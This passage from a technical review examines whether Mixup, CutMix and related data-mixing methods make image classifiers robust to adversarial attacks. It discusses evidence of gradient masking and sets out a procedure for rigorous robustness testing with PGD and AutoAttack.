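| 0.005 | 39.00 | 42.59 | 34.05 | 39.19 |
| 0.01 | 23.25 | 27.61 | 13.28 | 18.58 |

At a limit of 0.01, Mixup raised accuracy by 5.3 points under I-FGSM, slightly more than the 4.4 points under FGSM. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, 69.14% and 69.42%, so Mixup probably moved the decision boundary a little further from some images. The gain is modest, though, and more than four fifths of the images were still misclassified.

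The gain also depended on how else the network was trained. Choi and colleagues repeated the test with three forms of knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Under I-FGSM with a limit of 0.01, Mixup added 3.4 points to the first, 3.8 to the second and only 0.1 to the third.

In the original Mixup paper, ten-step I-FGSM left a Mixup network with 0.4% accuracy on ImageNet at a limit of 4/255. This result could differ from Choi and colleagues' because the limit was higher, but the networks and images also differ. Testing one network at limits from 1/255 to 8/255 would separate these explanations.

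Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a less favourable conclusion at a limit of 1/255. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with Mixup, Manifold Mixup, CutMix or Cutout, and attacked the networks with PGD. They varied the share of training images altered from 10% to 100%, and averaged the results over three runs. They tested each method both with and without classical augmentation, a random combination of rotations, horizontal flips and colour changes.

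Used alone, Mixup, Manifold Mixup and CutMix made the networks clearly less robust than training with no augmentation. Robustness fell further as the share of mixed images grew, although CutMix and Manifold Mixup improved accuracy on unaltered images. When combined with classical augmentation, each of the three made the networks more robust than no augmentation did.

That improvement may not come from the mixing. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues rated the gain from classical augmentation (flips, rotations and colour changes) as large on its own, but as only slight when combined with Mixup, Manifold Mixup or CutMix. By this rating, adding the mixing removed some of the protection. Most users of Mixup and CutMix also flip and crop their images, so the combined results are more relevant to practice than those for mixing alone.

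To look for a cause, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues moved each test image a fixed distance in random directions and counted how often the prediction changed. This measure, which they called the roughness of the decision function, correlated strongly with errors under PGD. Networks trained with Mixup alone became rougher as the share of mixed images increased. A network that changes smoothly between training images may therefore not be smooth in every direction around them.

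Choi and colleagues found that Mixup helped slightly at low limits. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that Mixup alone did harm, and that adding it to classical augmentation gave a smaller benefit than classical augmentation alone. The second experiment is broader and has repeated runs, but it used different networks and ordinary augmentations. The effect of Mixup at low limits is therefore uncertain.

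### Puzzle Mix

Puzzle Mix (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) is a newer mixing method with reported gains under both FGSM and PGD, but its most robust version includes some adversarial training. The method is designed to keep the important parts of both images visible. It computes the input gradient of each image and treats pixels with large gradients as important. It then chooses a mask that keeps the more important region at each position, and moves regions so that important ones don't cover each other. It mixes the labels in proportion to the mask.

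The program has already computed the input gradients, so it can also use them to attack some of the training images in one step without computing more gradients. Kim and colleagues attacked each image with a probability of 10% in their main CIFAR-100 experiments. The table gives error rates (%) under FGSM at limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for Tiny ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-100, wide residual | CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, PreAct ResNet-18 |
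|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.92 | 88.89 | 91.85 |
| Mixup | 56.60 | 70.09 | 88.68 |
| Manifold Mixup | 60.70 | 73.09 | 89.25 |
| CutMix | 79.34 | 86.38 | 87.19 |
| Puzzle Mix | 63.71 | 79.47 | 92.52 |
| Puzzle Mix with some attacked images | 47.18 | 57.11 | 82.07 |

When trained without attacked images, Puzzle Mix was the most accurate method on unaltered images in all three columns, but it did worse than Mixup under FGSM in all three. On Tiny ImageNet, it did slightly worse than standard training. CutMix raised the wide network's FGSM error by 15 points over standard training, but lowered the error of the other two networks by 2.5 and 4.7 points. CutMix's large gain on ImageNet therefore does not predict its effect on other data, even under a one-step attack.

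A further experiment on Tiny ImageNet isolated the effect of the attacked images. Without attacked images, the FGSM error was 92.70%. It fell to 86.09% when the probability of attacking an image was 10%, and to 79.76% when it was 30%. The robustness gain came from adversarial training, which also raised the error on unaltered images from 37.58% to 40.52% over the same range.

Even that gain was mostly limited to FGSM. On CIFAR-100, the wide network trained on some attacked images had an error of 47.18% under FGSM but 90.18% under seven-step PGD at the same limit. Kim and colleagues also trained a variant with the attack always at full strength instead of scaled down by a random factor. This lowered the FGSM error to 43.16% but raised the PGD error to 91.19%, so choosing between the two networks by FGSM error would favour the one that was slightly weaker against PGD.

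Kim and colleagues also plotted errors under PGD at a limit of 4/255 for networks trained with different mixing methods on CIFAR-100, and Puzzle Mix had the lowest error. However, they used a version of Puzzle Mix trained on some attacked images, while the other methods were trained on none. The results support combining Puzzle Mix with adversarial training, but they aren't evidence that its mixing rule alone gives better protection against PGD.

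### AutoAttack and the missing tests of CutMix

Few results under AutoAttack are available for networks trained with mixing alone. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (Amerehi and Healy, 2024) compared Mixup with other training methods on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 0.03 (about 8/255), Mixup's error was about 1% higher than that of standard training.

Mixup did better in their other tests. It lowered the average error on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and 40-step PGD, at limits of both 0.03 and 0.3. But the PGD attack was probably weaker than its number of steps suggests. At a limit of 0.3, where every pixel may change by up to 76 out of 255, a standard wide network's error was only 94.82%. In the experiments of Lamb and colleagues, twenty steps at about a tenth of that limit raised the error of standard networks on CIFAR-10 to 100%. The 40-step attack therefore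 seems to have missed many adversarial examples, perhaps because of its settings.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested 326 publicly available ImageNet models. Nearly all of those without adversarial training had an accuracy below 0.1 under AutoAttack. Some of the 326 models were trained with the A1, A2 and A3 recipes, which use both Mixup and CutMix. These recipes also change many other parts of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, but it offers no sign that mixing makes a model resist strong attacks.

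Hesse and colleagues' main measure of adversarial robustness is the geometric mean of a model's FGSM and PGD accuracy (the square root of their product), divided by its accuracy on unaltered images. This makes it hard for a model to score well by resisting FGSM alone. A model with 40% accuracy under FGSM and 0.4% under PGD has a geometric mean of only 4%, whereas the ordinary average would be 20.2%.

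CutMix has been tested less thoroughly than Mixup against multi-step attacks. Lamb and colleagues left it out of their multi-step tests, and so did Amerehi and Healy. The most systematic multi-step test of CutMix, by Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues, used a perturbation limit of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. Saha and Garain ran a black-box attack on it, but with only 100 queries per image.

Newer work has done little to fill the gap. *S²-FracMix* (2026), for example, tests CutMix only against FGSM. The most needed experiment is a repeat of Lamb and colleagues' work on Mixup, with CutMix added and AutoAttack as a final test. If CutMix's large FGSM gain on ImageNet reflects real robustness, a substantial part of it should remain under multi-step attacks.

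## Whether the gain is real or comes from misleading gradients

Mixup networks keep much of their accuracy under FGSM but lose almost all of it when the attacker takes more steps. This could be gradient masking, where a network appears robust because its gradient misleads the attacker, even though adversarial examples remain nearby. Most of Mixup's gain at a perturbation limit of 8/255 probably comes from a misleading first gradient, although Mixup may also push adversarial examples slightly further from the image. One-step attacks often fail on ordinary networks too, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from mixing.

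### Gradient masking and its signs

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) used the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to the image usually doesn't change the label, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. A transfer attack still works if the attacker trains a smooth substitute model to copy the classifier's labels.

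Papernot and colleagues tested this on defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients around the training images. On handwritten digits, FGSM failed when it used the distilled network's own gradients but succeeded when it used a substitute network's gradients.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their adapted attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The design of these defences guaranteed the masking, for example by adding randomness or an operation with no gradient. A Mixup network has the same layers as an ordinary one, so any masking would have to come from what it learns in training.

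Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

1. One-step attacks do more damage than multi-step ones, which suggests that the multi-step attack is stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker knows more.
3. An attack with no perturbation limit leaves some accuracy, although it could turn every image into the same grey square.
4. Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
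5. Raising the limit does not increase the damage.

Mixup shows few signs of misleading gradients. In the original ImageNet test, ten-step I-FGSM did more damage than FGSM, and white-box FGSM did more damage than transferred FGSM. In the CIFAR-100 test by Choi and colleagues, accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation limit rose.

Saha and Garain's results on CIFAR-10 are less clear. With only 100 queries per image, the gradient-free Square attack did about as much damage to the Mixup network as white-box FGSM, and more to the CutMix network. This could be a sign of misleading gradients, because a black-box attack should not match a white-box one so easily. But FGSM is a weak white-box attack, and a multi-step attack might have done far more damage than either.

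A defence can also rely on masking without showing any of the five signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes one that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and had passed all five checks in earlier work. On a hundred ImageNet classes at a limit of 4/255, one version kept 60.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD, against 50.9% for the same network without noise. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 42.6%, so the noise had made the network less robust.

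### Two readings of the Mixup result

There are two ways to explain why Mixup helps against FGSM but hardly at all against twenty steps.

If the gain comes from misleading gradients, adversarial examples are as close to the image as they are for an ordinary network, but the gradient at the original image points in a poor direction for finding them. FGSM therefore misses adversarial examples that a multi-step attack finds.

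One explanation is that Mixup moves adversarial examples slightly further from the original image, but the usual limit on perturbation size is too large to show it. Suppose the nearest adversarial example lies 1/255 from an image for an ordinary network and 1.5/255 for a Mixup network. A strong attack with a limit of 8/255 would find both, so the two networks would score the same. With a limit of 1.25/255, it would fool only the ordinary network.

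A network could have both more distant adversarial examples and misleading gradients, but greater distance alone can't explain the large FGSM gain at 8/255. For most images that survive FGSM at this limit, a twenty-step attack finds an adversarial example within the same limit, so the first gradient was a poor guide for those images.

### The unbounded test of Manifold Mixup

Verma and colleagues checked their networks for the third sign of gradient masking, which is that a network keeps some accuracy under an unbounded attack. They ran PGD for 200 steps of size 0.01 with no perturbation limit. Accuracy fell to 1% for Mixup and 0% for Manifold Mixup. They took this as evidence that the improvement did not come primarily from gradient masking.

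The test is easy to pass. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 200 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel across its whole range twice, while a limit of 8/255 allows a move of only 0.031. The attack counts as successful even if the picture is unrecognisable when the network misclassifies it. The attack also recomputes the gradient 200 times, so its success is little evidence about whether the first gradient was misleading. Lamb and colleagues later brought Mixup's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 1% with a twenty-step attack limited to 8/255, and a network that fails within a small limit will generally fail with no limit.

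Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, attacked a range of CIFAR-10 networks and identified six that masked their gradients. Unbounded PGD reduced five of them to 0% accuracy and the sixth to 4%, so the unbounded test would have missed the masking in five of the six. Passing the test therefore rules out only severe masking, in which even repeated gradient steps fail to find adversarial examples.

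### What a fall from FGSM to PGD shows

Gomes proposes that a large drop in accuracy between a reasonable one-step attack and a stronger one is another sign of masking. Gomes reasons that a robust network has few adversarial examples within the limit, so a better search should find few more. A note left in the text shows that Gomes was not entirely sure of this argument.

By this rule, networks trained with Mixup mask their gradients, but so do ordinary networks. The table gives some of Gomes's results at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

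| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 25 steps | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 20 epochs | 81.5% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.29 |
| Standard, 100 epochs | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 |
| On FGSM examples, limit 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.07 |
| On PGD examples, limit 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 |

The ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs with no defence fell from 43% accuracy under FGSM to 0% under PGD. The one trained for 20 epochs had only 3% accuracy under FGSM. Longer training apparently raised FGSM accuracy by 40 points without adding any robustness at this limit. The accuracies are all multiples of half a point, so Gomes probably used about 200 test images, but sampling error can't account for a gap this large.

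A steep fall therefore doesn't show that mixing caused masking. In the CIFAR-10 test by Lamb and colleagues, accuracy fell more steeply for Mixup than for standard training. But both networks ended near zero, so each fall is practically equal to the network's FGSM accuracy, and Mixup's steeper fall shows only that it did better under FGSM.

Gomes also looked for measurements that would show the degree of masking. One of the two most successful is the cosine of the angle between the changes that FGSM and ten-step PGD make to an image. If both attacks moved every pixel by the full limit, a cosine of 0.72 would mean that they agreed on the direction for 86% of pixel values, and a cosine of 0.06 would mean 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

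The other successful measurement, PGD collinearity, is the average cosine between the perturbations after successive PGD steps. It was 0.59 for the network trained on PGD examples and 0.04 for the ordinary network trained for 100 epochs.

On both measurements, that ordinary network scored as badly as the networks Gomes had identified as masking gradients. A low score for a Mixup network would therefore be hard to interpret without the score of an ordinary network with the same architecture and length of training. If the Mixup network's cosine were clearly lower than the ordinary network's, that would be evidence that mixing itself makes the first gradient less reliable.

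Adversarially trained networks allow a different comparison, because strong attacks don't reduce their accuracy to zero. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) compares a network trained with Mixup and adversarial training to one trained with another form of adversarial training. Increasing the attack from 10 to 1,000 PGD steps reduced the Mixup network's accuracy from 45.0% to 36.4%, and the other network's from 48.5% to 46.5%. On a smaller network, accuracy fell by 4.1 points with Mixup and 1.9 points with the other method. This suggests that mixing makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, but the two training methods differed in more than the mixing.

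### Networks trained on FGSM examples

Training on one-step adversarial examples is the best-known way to get high FGSM accuracy without robustness. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains that the network can lower its training loss either by learning to classify every image within the limit correctly or by changing its loss surface so that the one-step attack produces weak examples.

The evidence comes from an ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step examples. At a perturbation limit of 16/256, a one-step attack caused an error of 26.6% when it used the network's own gradients (white-box) and 36.3% when its examples came from a different, ordinary network (black-box). The trained network's gradients had not vanished, since they were longer on average than those of an ordinary network of the same design, 0.17 against 0.10. But the loss curved so sharply near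 each image that they pointed in a poor direction for the attack. The cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02, against 0.13 for the ordinary network.

Papernot and colleagues had seen a similar effect on handwritten digits. They trained a network on FGSM examples with a limit of 0.15 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale and attacked it with a limit of 0.3. FGSM fooled the network on 10.1% of images when it used the network's own gradients and on 38.5% when it used those of a substitute model. When they trained with a limit of 0.3, both figures were below 2%.

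The outcome can also differ between runs of the same method. Gomes trained two networks on FGSM examples with a limit of 8/255. One scored 33.5% under FGSM and 27.5% under PGD, much like a network trained on PGD examples. The other scored 73% under FGSM but 0% under PGD, so a test with FGSM alone would have made it look more than twice as robust as the first.

Unlike this kind of training, Mixup includes no attack in its training loop, so training does not reward the network for weakening one. Any gradient masking would be a side effect of fitting the mixed images and labels. The transfer results on ImageNet are also evidence against masking, since attacks using the Mixup network's own gradients were still more effective than those using another network's.

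### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is a closer comparison, because it also softens the labels and involves no attack. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* had presented it as a defence, at least against gradient-based attacks. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, tested it with stronger ones. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared it with an adversarially trained network at a limit of 8/255:

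| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| FGSM | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| APGD, 100 steps | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| ODI, 20 steps and 20 restarts | 0.2% | 49.1% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and ODI restarts the attack from points chosen to give varied outputs. Under ordinary PGD, label smoothing seemed far better than adversarial training. Twenty steps of PGD even did less damage than the single step of FGSM, which is the first sign of gradient masking. Fu and colleagues concluded that PGD's search got stuck in poor directions, and that larger steps and new starting points freed it.

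Fu and colleagues used a very high smoothing factor, 0.9, which gives the correct class a label of only 0.19 and each of the nine others 0.09. They saw a strong effect only above a factor of about 0.3. By Carratino and colleagues' calculation, Mixup with α = 1 gives the correct class an average label of 0.775 on ten classes, which corresponds to a smoothing factor of 0.25, just below that level. The comparison is rough, since Mixup also changes the images and its labels vary from one example to the next.

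Ordinary 20-step PGD defeated Mixup on almost every CIFAR-10 image but left the label-smoothed network with three quarters of its accuracy. If Mixup masks gradients, it does so much more weakly than label smoothing, and a multi-step attack on it doesn't need special starting points.

Combining soft labels with one-step training can also make a network look more robust than it is. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes a network built to show this, trained on FGSM examples with label smoothing and a larger random start. It did well under PGD and kept high accuracy on unaltered images, but gradient masking inflated its apparent robustness.

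### Masking without a deliberate defence

Gradients can mislead an attacker even if nobody set out to defend the network. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained standard classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. Under APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, one ResNet-20 kept 16.8% accuracy at a limit of 4/255, 64.7% at 16/255, and 64.4% at 255/255, where the attacker may set every pixel to any value. A larger limit made the attack weaker, which is the fifth sign of masking.

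The cause was rounding. For one ballot image, the network's scores for the two classes were about 49 and −49. Converting these scores to probabilities gave the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the software rounded to zero. The correct class then had a probability of exactly 1, so the gradient of the loss was exactly zero. An attack that follows the sign of this gradient leaves the image unchanged. When Mahmood and colleagues computed the attacker's loss from the scores instead of the probabilities, accuracy fell to 0% at every limit they tested.

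If a network is so confident that some of its gradients round to zero, FGSM will fail on those images and the network will look more robust than it is. This kind of masking is unlikely to explain Mixup's gain, because soft labels discourage such extreme confidence. It could instead inflate the ordinary network's robustness, and so understate Mixup's gain.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found severe gradient masking in a network made entirely of standard, differentiable parts, none of them designed to mask gradients. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and trained only the added part, on attacked images, for at most one epoch. Accuracy was 91% on unaltered images and 88% under 50-step PGD with five restarts, but 1% under the Square attack and 0% when the attacker bypassed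 the added part in computing the gradient. Unlike Mixup, this network would have failed the unbounded test, since its accuracy didn't reach zero even when the perturbation limit covered the full range of pixel values.

Mixing has also masked gradients when applied to the images being classified instead of the training images. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence that mixes each incoming image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. The underlying adversarially trained network had 42.5% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The defence seemed to raise this to 63.4% under an attack that ignored the mixing. When the gradient calculation included the mixing, 50 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 43.9%. Ordinary Mixup training leaves no random step in the finished network, so it can't mask gradients in this way.

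### Accuracy at many small limits

Strong attacks with small limits should give different results under the two readings. One could train an ordinary network and a Mixup network in the same way, attack both at limits such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and plot accuracy against the limit. If adversarial examples are as close to the original images for the Mixup network as for the ordinary one, the two curves should coincide, apart from any difference in accuracy on unaltered images. If Mixup moves them further away, the Mixup curve should lie to the right. The attacks have to be strong at every limit and include black-box attacks, or gradient masking could distort these curves too.

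Choi and colleagues' results for ten-step I-FGSM on CIFAR-100 allow a rough version of this test. By interpolation, the Mixup network did as well at a limit of 0.01 as the ordinary network would at about 0.0087, and as well at 0.005 as the ordinary network would at about 0.0042. Mixup therefore seems to have moved adversarial examples between 15% and 20% further away. The gain was also about as large under I-FGSM as under FGSM, so it doesn't look like gradient masking at these limits.

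A shift of that size would be real but small, raising a typical distance of 1/255 to less than 1.2/255. That makes no visible difference at a limit of 8/255 and can't explain gains of 20 or 30 points under FGSM. Even this shift is uncertain, because ten-step I-FGSM is not a very strong attack, and Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that Mixup alone made networks less robust to PGD at 1/255. No comparable results at several small limits are available for CutMix, which has the larger FGSM gains on ImageNet.

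## How to test a claim of robustness

Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on a network's robustness, so a claim that Mixup or CutMix protects a network must be tested with attacks strong enough to refute it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compiled a checklist for avoiding the most common testing errors, but warned against following it blindly because an ineffective defence could pass every item. Networks trained with Mixup or CutMix are easier to test than many other defended networks because they have no random or non-differentiable parts for an attack to work around.

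### A procedure in ten steps

1. State the perturbation limit in pixel units, such as 8/255, and say what the attacker knows. Otherwise nobody can repeat the test or refute the claim. A bare limit of 0.03 is ambiguous. It means about 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but about 4/255 if the program has rescaled them to run from −1 to 1.
2. Train an ordinary network with the same architecture, number of epochs, flips and crops, and report both networks' accuracy on unaltered images. In Gomes's experiments, longer training apparently raised FGSM accuracy by 40 points, so a mismatch here could pass for an effect of mixing. If accuracy on unaltered images still differs, attack only the images that both networks classify correctly.
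3. Report FGSM only beside PGD at the same limit. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM to show that networks behave almost linearly, not as a strong test. Verma and colleagues set a good example by reporting both outcomes for Manifold Mixup.
4. Raise the number of PGD steps until accuracy stops falling. A simple check is to double the number and see whether accuracy changes. For a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to settle within 100 or 1,000 steps. An attacker who can afford 100 steps can nearly always afford 1,000, so a small number of steps is not a realistic restriction.
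5. Start the attack from ten or more random points within the limit, and use more than one loss. An attack can get stuck from one starting point and succeed from another. Count an image as robust only if it survives every run.
6. Run AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed as a minimum test for any new defence. Its settings are the same for every network, so testers can't weaken it by a poor choice.
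7. Add transfer attacks and attacks that only query the network. Both should succeed less often than white-box attacks. If they don't, the white-box attack has probably gone wrong. Make the transfer examples on a network as similar as possible to the target, which here means a second network trained with the same mixing, and also on an ordinary network.
8. Plot accuracy against the limit, from values well below 1/255 up to the point where accuracy reaches zero. An 8-bit image can't record a change of 0.25/255, but such small limits show how far away the nearest adversarial examples are. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change gives the whole curve in one run.
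9. Include an adversarially trained network. Other teams have measured such networks carefully, so it shows whether the attack works. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, should have about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. It also gives a scale for judging a gain of one or two points.
10. Train each network several times from different random seeds and report the spread, which was 6.6 points for Mixup in one FGSM test. Publish the weights and code as well. When Athalye and colleagues tested other teams' defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

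### Why more steps may not be enough

A defence can keep much of its apparent accuracy until the tester changes several attack settings. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence that combines several networks and had 48% accuracy under its original PGD test. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and increasing the number of steps reduced it to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250. Further steps made no difference, but running the attack three times per image brought accuracy to 7%, and several runs of a different kind of attack brought it to zero. A tester who had stopped at 250 steps would still have overestimated the defence.

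*Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019) reports a milder example, in which a ResNet-50 trained with Mixup was attacked on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a limit of 8/255. Untargeted PGD, which lowers the network's confidence in the correct class, reduced accuracy to 3.6% after 10 steps, 3.2% after 50 and 3.1% after 200, so extra steps made little difference. Targeted PGD, which raises the network's confidence in a particular wrong class, reduced it to at most 1% after 10 steps.

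At least two thirds of the images still classified correctly after 200 untargeted steps therefore had an adversarial example within the limit. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 5.2% under the untargeted attack and again at most 1% under the targeted one. The last few points of accuracy that a Mixup network keeps under ordinary PGD may be due more to the attack's loss than to the network's robustness.

### AutoAttack's four parts

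AutoAttack consists of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Three use the network's gradients and take 100 steps per run, while the fourth uses only the network's outputs. Each attack can succeed on images that another misses.

The first part, APGD-CE, is a version of PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, meant to catch failures caused by a fixed step size. The attack starts with steps of twice the limit and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, the attack halves its step size and continues from the best image so far. The smaller steps let it escape cycles like the one in the two-pixel example.

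The second part is targeted APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The loss is

DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − ½(z₃ + z₄))

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_t is the score of the target class, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change this ratio. The attack therefore still works on a network whose scores are so extreme that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, as in the ballot-paper example. It runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

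FAB, the third part, looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between the correct class and a target class. It also tries nine targets. Because it minimises the size of the change instead of increasing a loss within a fixed limit on that size, it can succeed where a poor loss makes both versions of APGD fail.

The fourth part is the Square attack, with 5,000 queries per image. It needs no gradient, so it can find adversarial examples that the other three miss because of gradient masking.

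Croce and Hein applied the four parts to published CIFAR-10 defences. The table shows accuracy for three of them at a limit of about 8/255.

| Network | Unaltered images | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| With vanishing cross-entropy gradients | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
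| Built to mask gradients | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On the network trained on PGD examples, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other, and the Square attack does less damage, as expected. On the second network, APGD-CE hardly works, while the two attacks with other objectives halve the accuracy. On the third, FAB fails on every image and the Square attack does the most damage, which is a clear sign of masking.

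AutoAttack was run on 49 defended networks without random parts. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of them, and for 13 the drop was more than ten points. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, APGD-DLR was the most dependable. The accuracy it gave was never more than 12 points above the lowest of the four, whereas APGD-CE's was up to 89 points above.

On Mixup networks at a perturbation limit of 8/255, ordinary PGD leaves little accuracy for AutoAttack to reduce further. AutoAttack would be more informative at small limits, where some accuracy remains after PGD, and on CutMix networks.

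### Cheaper attacks

Researchers may test only with FGSM partly because stronger attacks can take a long time to run. *Guidance Through Surrogate* reports that running the full version of AutoAttack against adversarially trained networks on a single graphics processor took about 11 hours for a wide network on CIFAR-10 and nearly nine days for a ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images. Newer work has shortened such running times considerably.

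The targeted part of AutoAttack is slow because it repeats the attack for each wrong class. Al-Najjar and Jelasity presented an untargeted attack that starts with the cross-entropy loss and then switches to DLR in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, at a conference in April 2026. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, this attack reduced accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, while the targeted attack reduced it to 67.29% in 1,938 seconds. They tested only networks built to be robust, so the untargeted attack may not work as well on networks trained with mixing alone.

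*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation ordinary PGD needs without changing its result. With a fixed step size, an attack that returns to a perturbation it has already tried will repeat the same steps forever. Detecting this repetition and stopping the attack saved up to 96% of the computation.

Studies disagree about whether APGD is a stronger attack than PGD. Croce and Hein found that APGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 networks, but Doldo and colleagues found that PGD with a fixed step often did as well as APGD, or better. Testers can run both attacks to avoid relying on either finding.

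Networks that are easy to fool take little computation to test. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on an ImageNet picture. A program can drop each image as soon as an attack succeeds and use the long attacks only on the images that remain. For a Mixup network at 8/255, few images would remain, so a thorough test should take little more time than a short one.

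### Cases that AutoAttack misses

Boytsov and colleagues built a defence whose robustness AutoAttack greatly overestimates. It contains three networks with masked gradients and uses one, chosen at random, each time it classifies an image or computes a gradient. The masking defeats AutoAttack's gradient attacks, and the random choice disrupts its Square attack, which compares the outputs for slightly different images. In a CIFAR-10 version that also used adversarial training, accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for this defence. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness and suggests using another version, but that version contains only gradient attacks.

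Randomness can also get into a test by accident. Boytsov and colleagues point out that the programming library PyTorch keeps dropout active if the tester leaves the network in training mode. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network would then behave like a random mixture of networks. A tester can quickly check a Mixup or CutMix network for this by classifying the same image twice and confirming that the scores are identical.

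No fixed set of attacks can adequately test every defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had already been tested with attacks designed for them. Better attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, but no single strategy would have worked on every one. The paper concludes that testers have to adapt the attack to each defence by hand. With Mixup and CutMix, the soft labels deserve particular attention, because very strong label smoothing has caused ordinary PGD to miss adversarial examples.

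### Mixup Inference

Mixup Inference, which also mixes the images a network has to classify, looked strong until other researchers tested it with a better attack. Pang and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over many random blends of each incoming image, and gave two reasons why this should help. Blending shrinks the perturbation, for example from 8/255 to 4.8/255 when the incoming image has a share of 0.6 in the blend. It also puts the perturbation on a different picture from the one the attacker designed it for.

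Most of the tests used an attacker who didn't know about the blending. Under 200 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255, the blending raised the accuracy of a Mixup network on CIFAR-10 from 3.1% to 18.3%. For a network that combined Mixup with adversarial training, the apparent gain was about 21 points. The blending also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, by about ten points for the first network and five for the second.

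Pang and colleagues also tried the blending on a network trained without Mixup, where accuracy was only 6.1%. They took this as evidence that the defence exploits the linear behaviour that Mixup training produces, rather than just adding randomness. But this test also used an attacker unaware of the blending. It shows which combination disrupts that attack more, and that combination may not be the more robust one.

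The original evaluation included an attack that took the blending into account, but it lowered the stronger network's accuracy only from about 63% to 57%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* treats this small drop as a warning sign, since an attacker who knows about a defence should usually do much better than one who doesn't. Its own attack removed all but 1.4 points of the gain from blending, so the remaining robustness came almost entirely from the network's training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* also reports a large loss of accuracy, under an attack that made no use of the blending.

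### Three published tests

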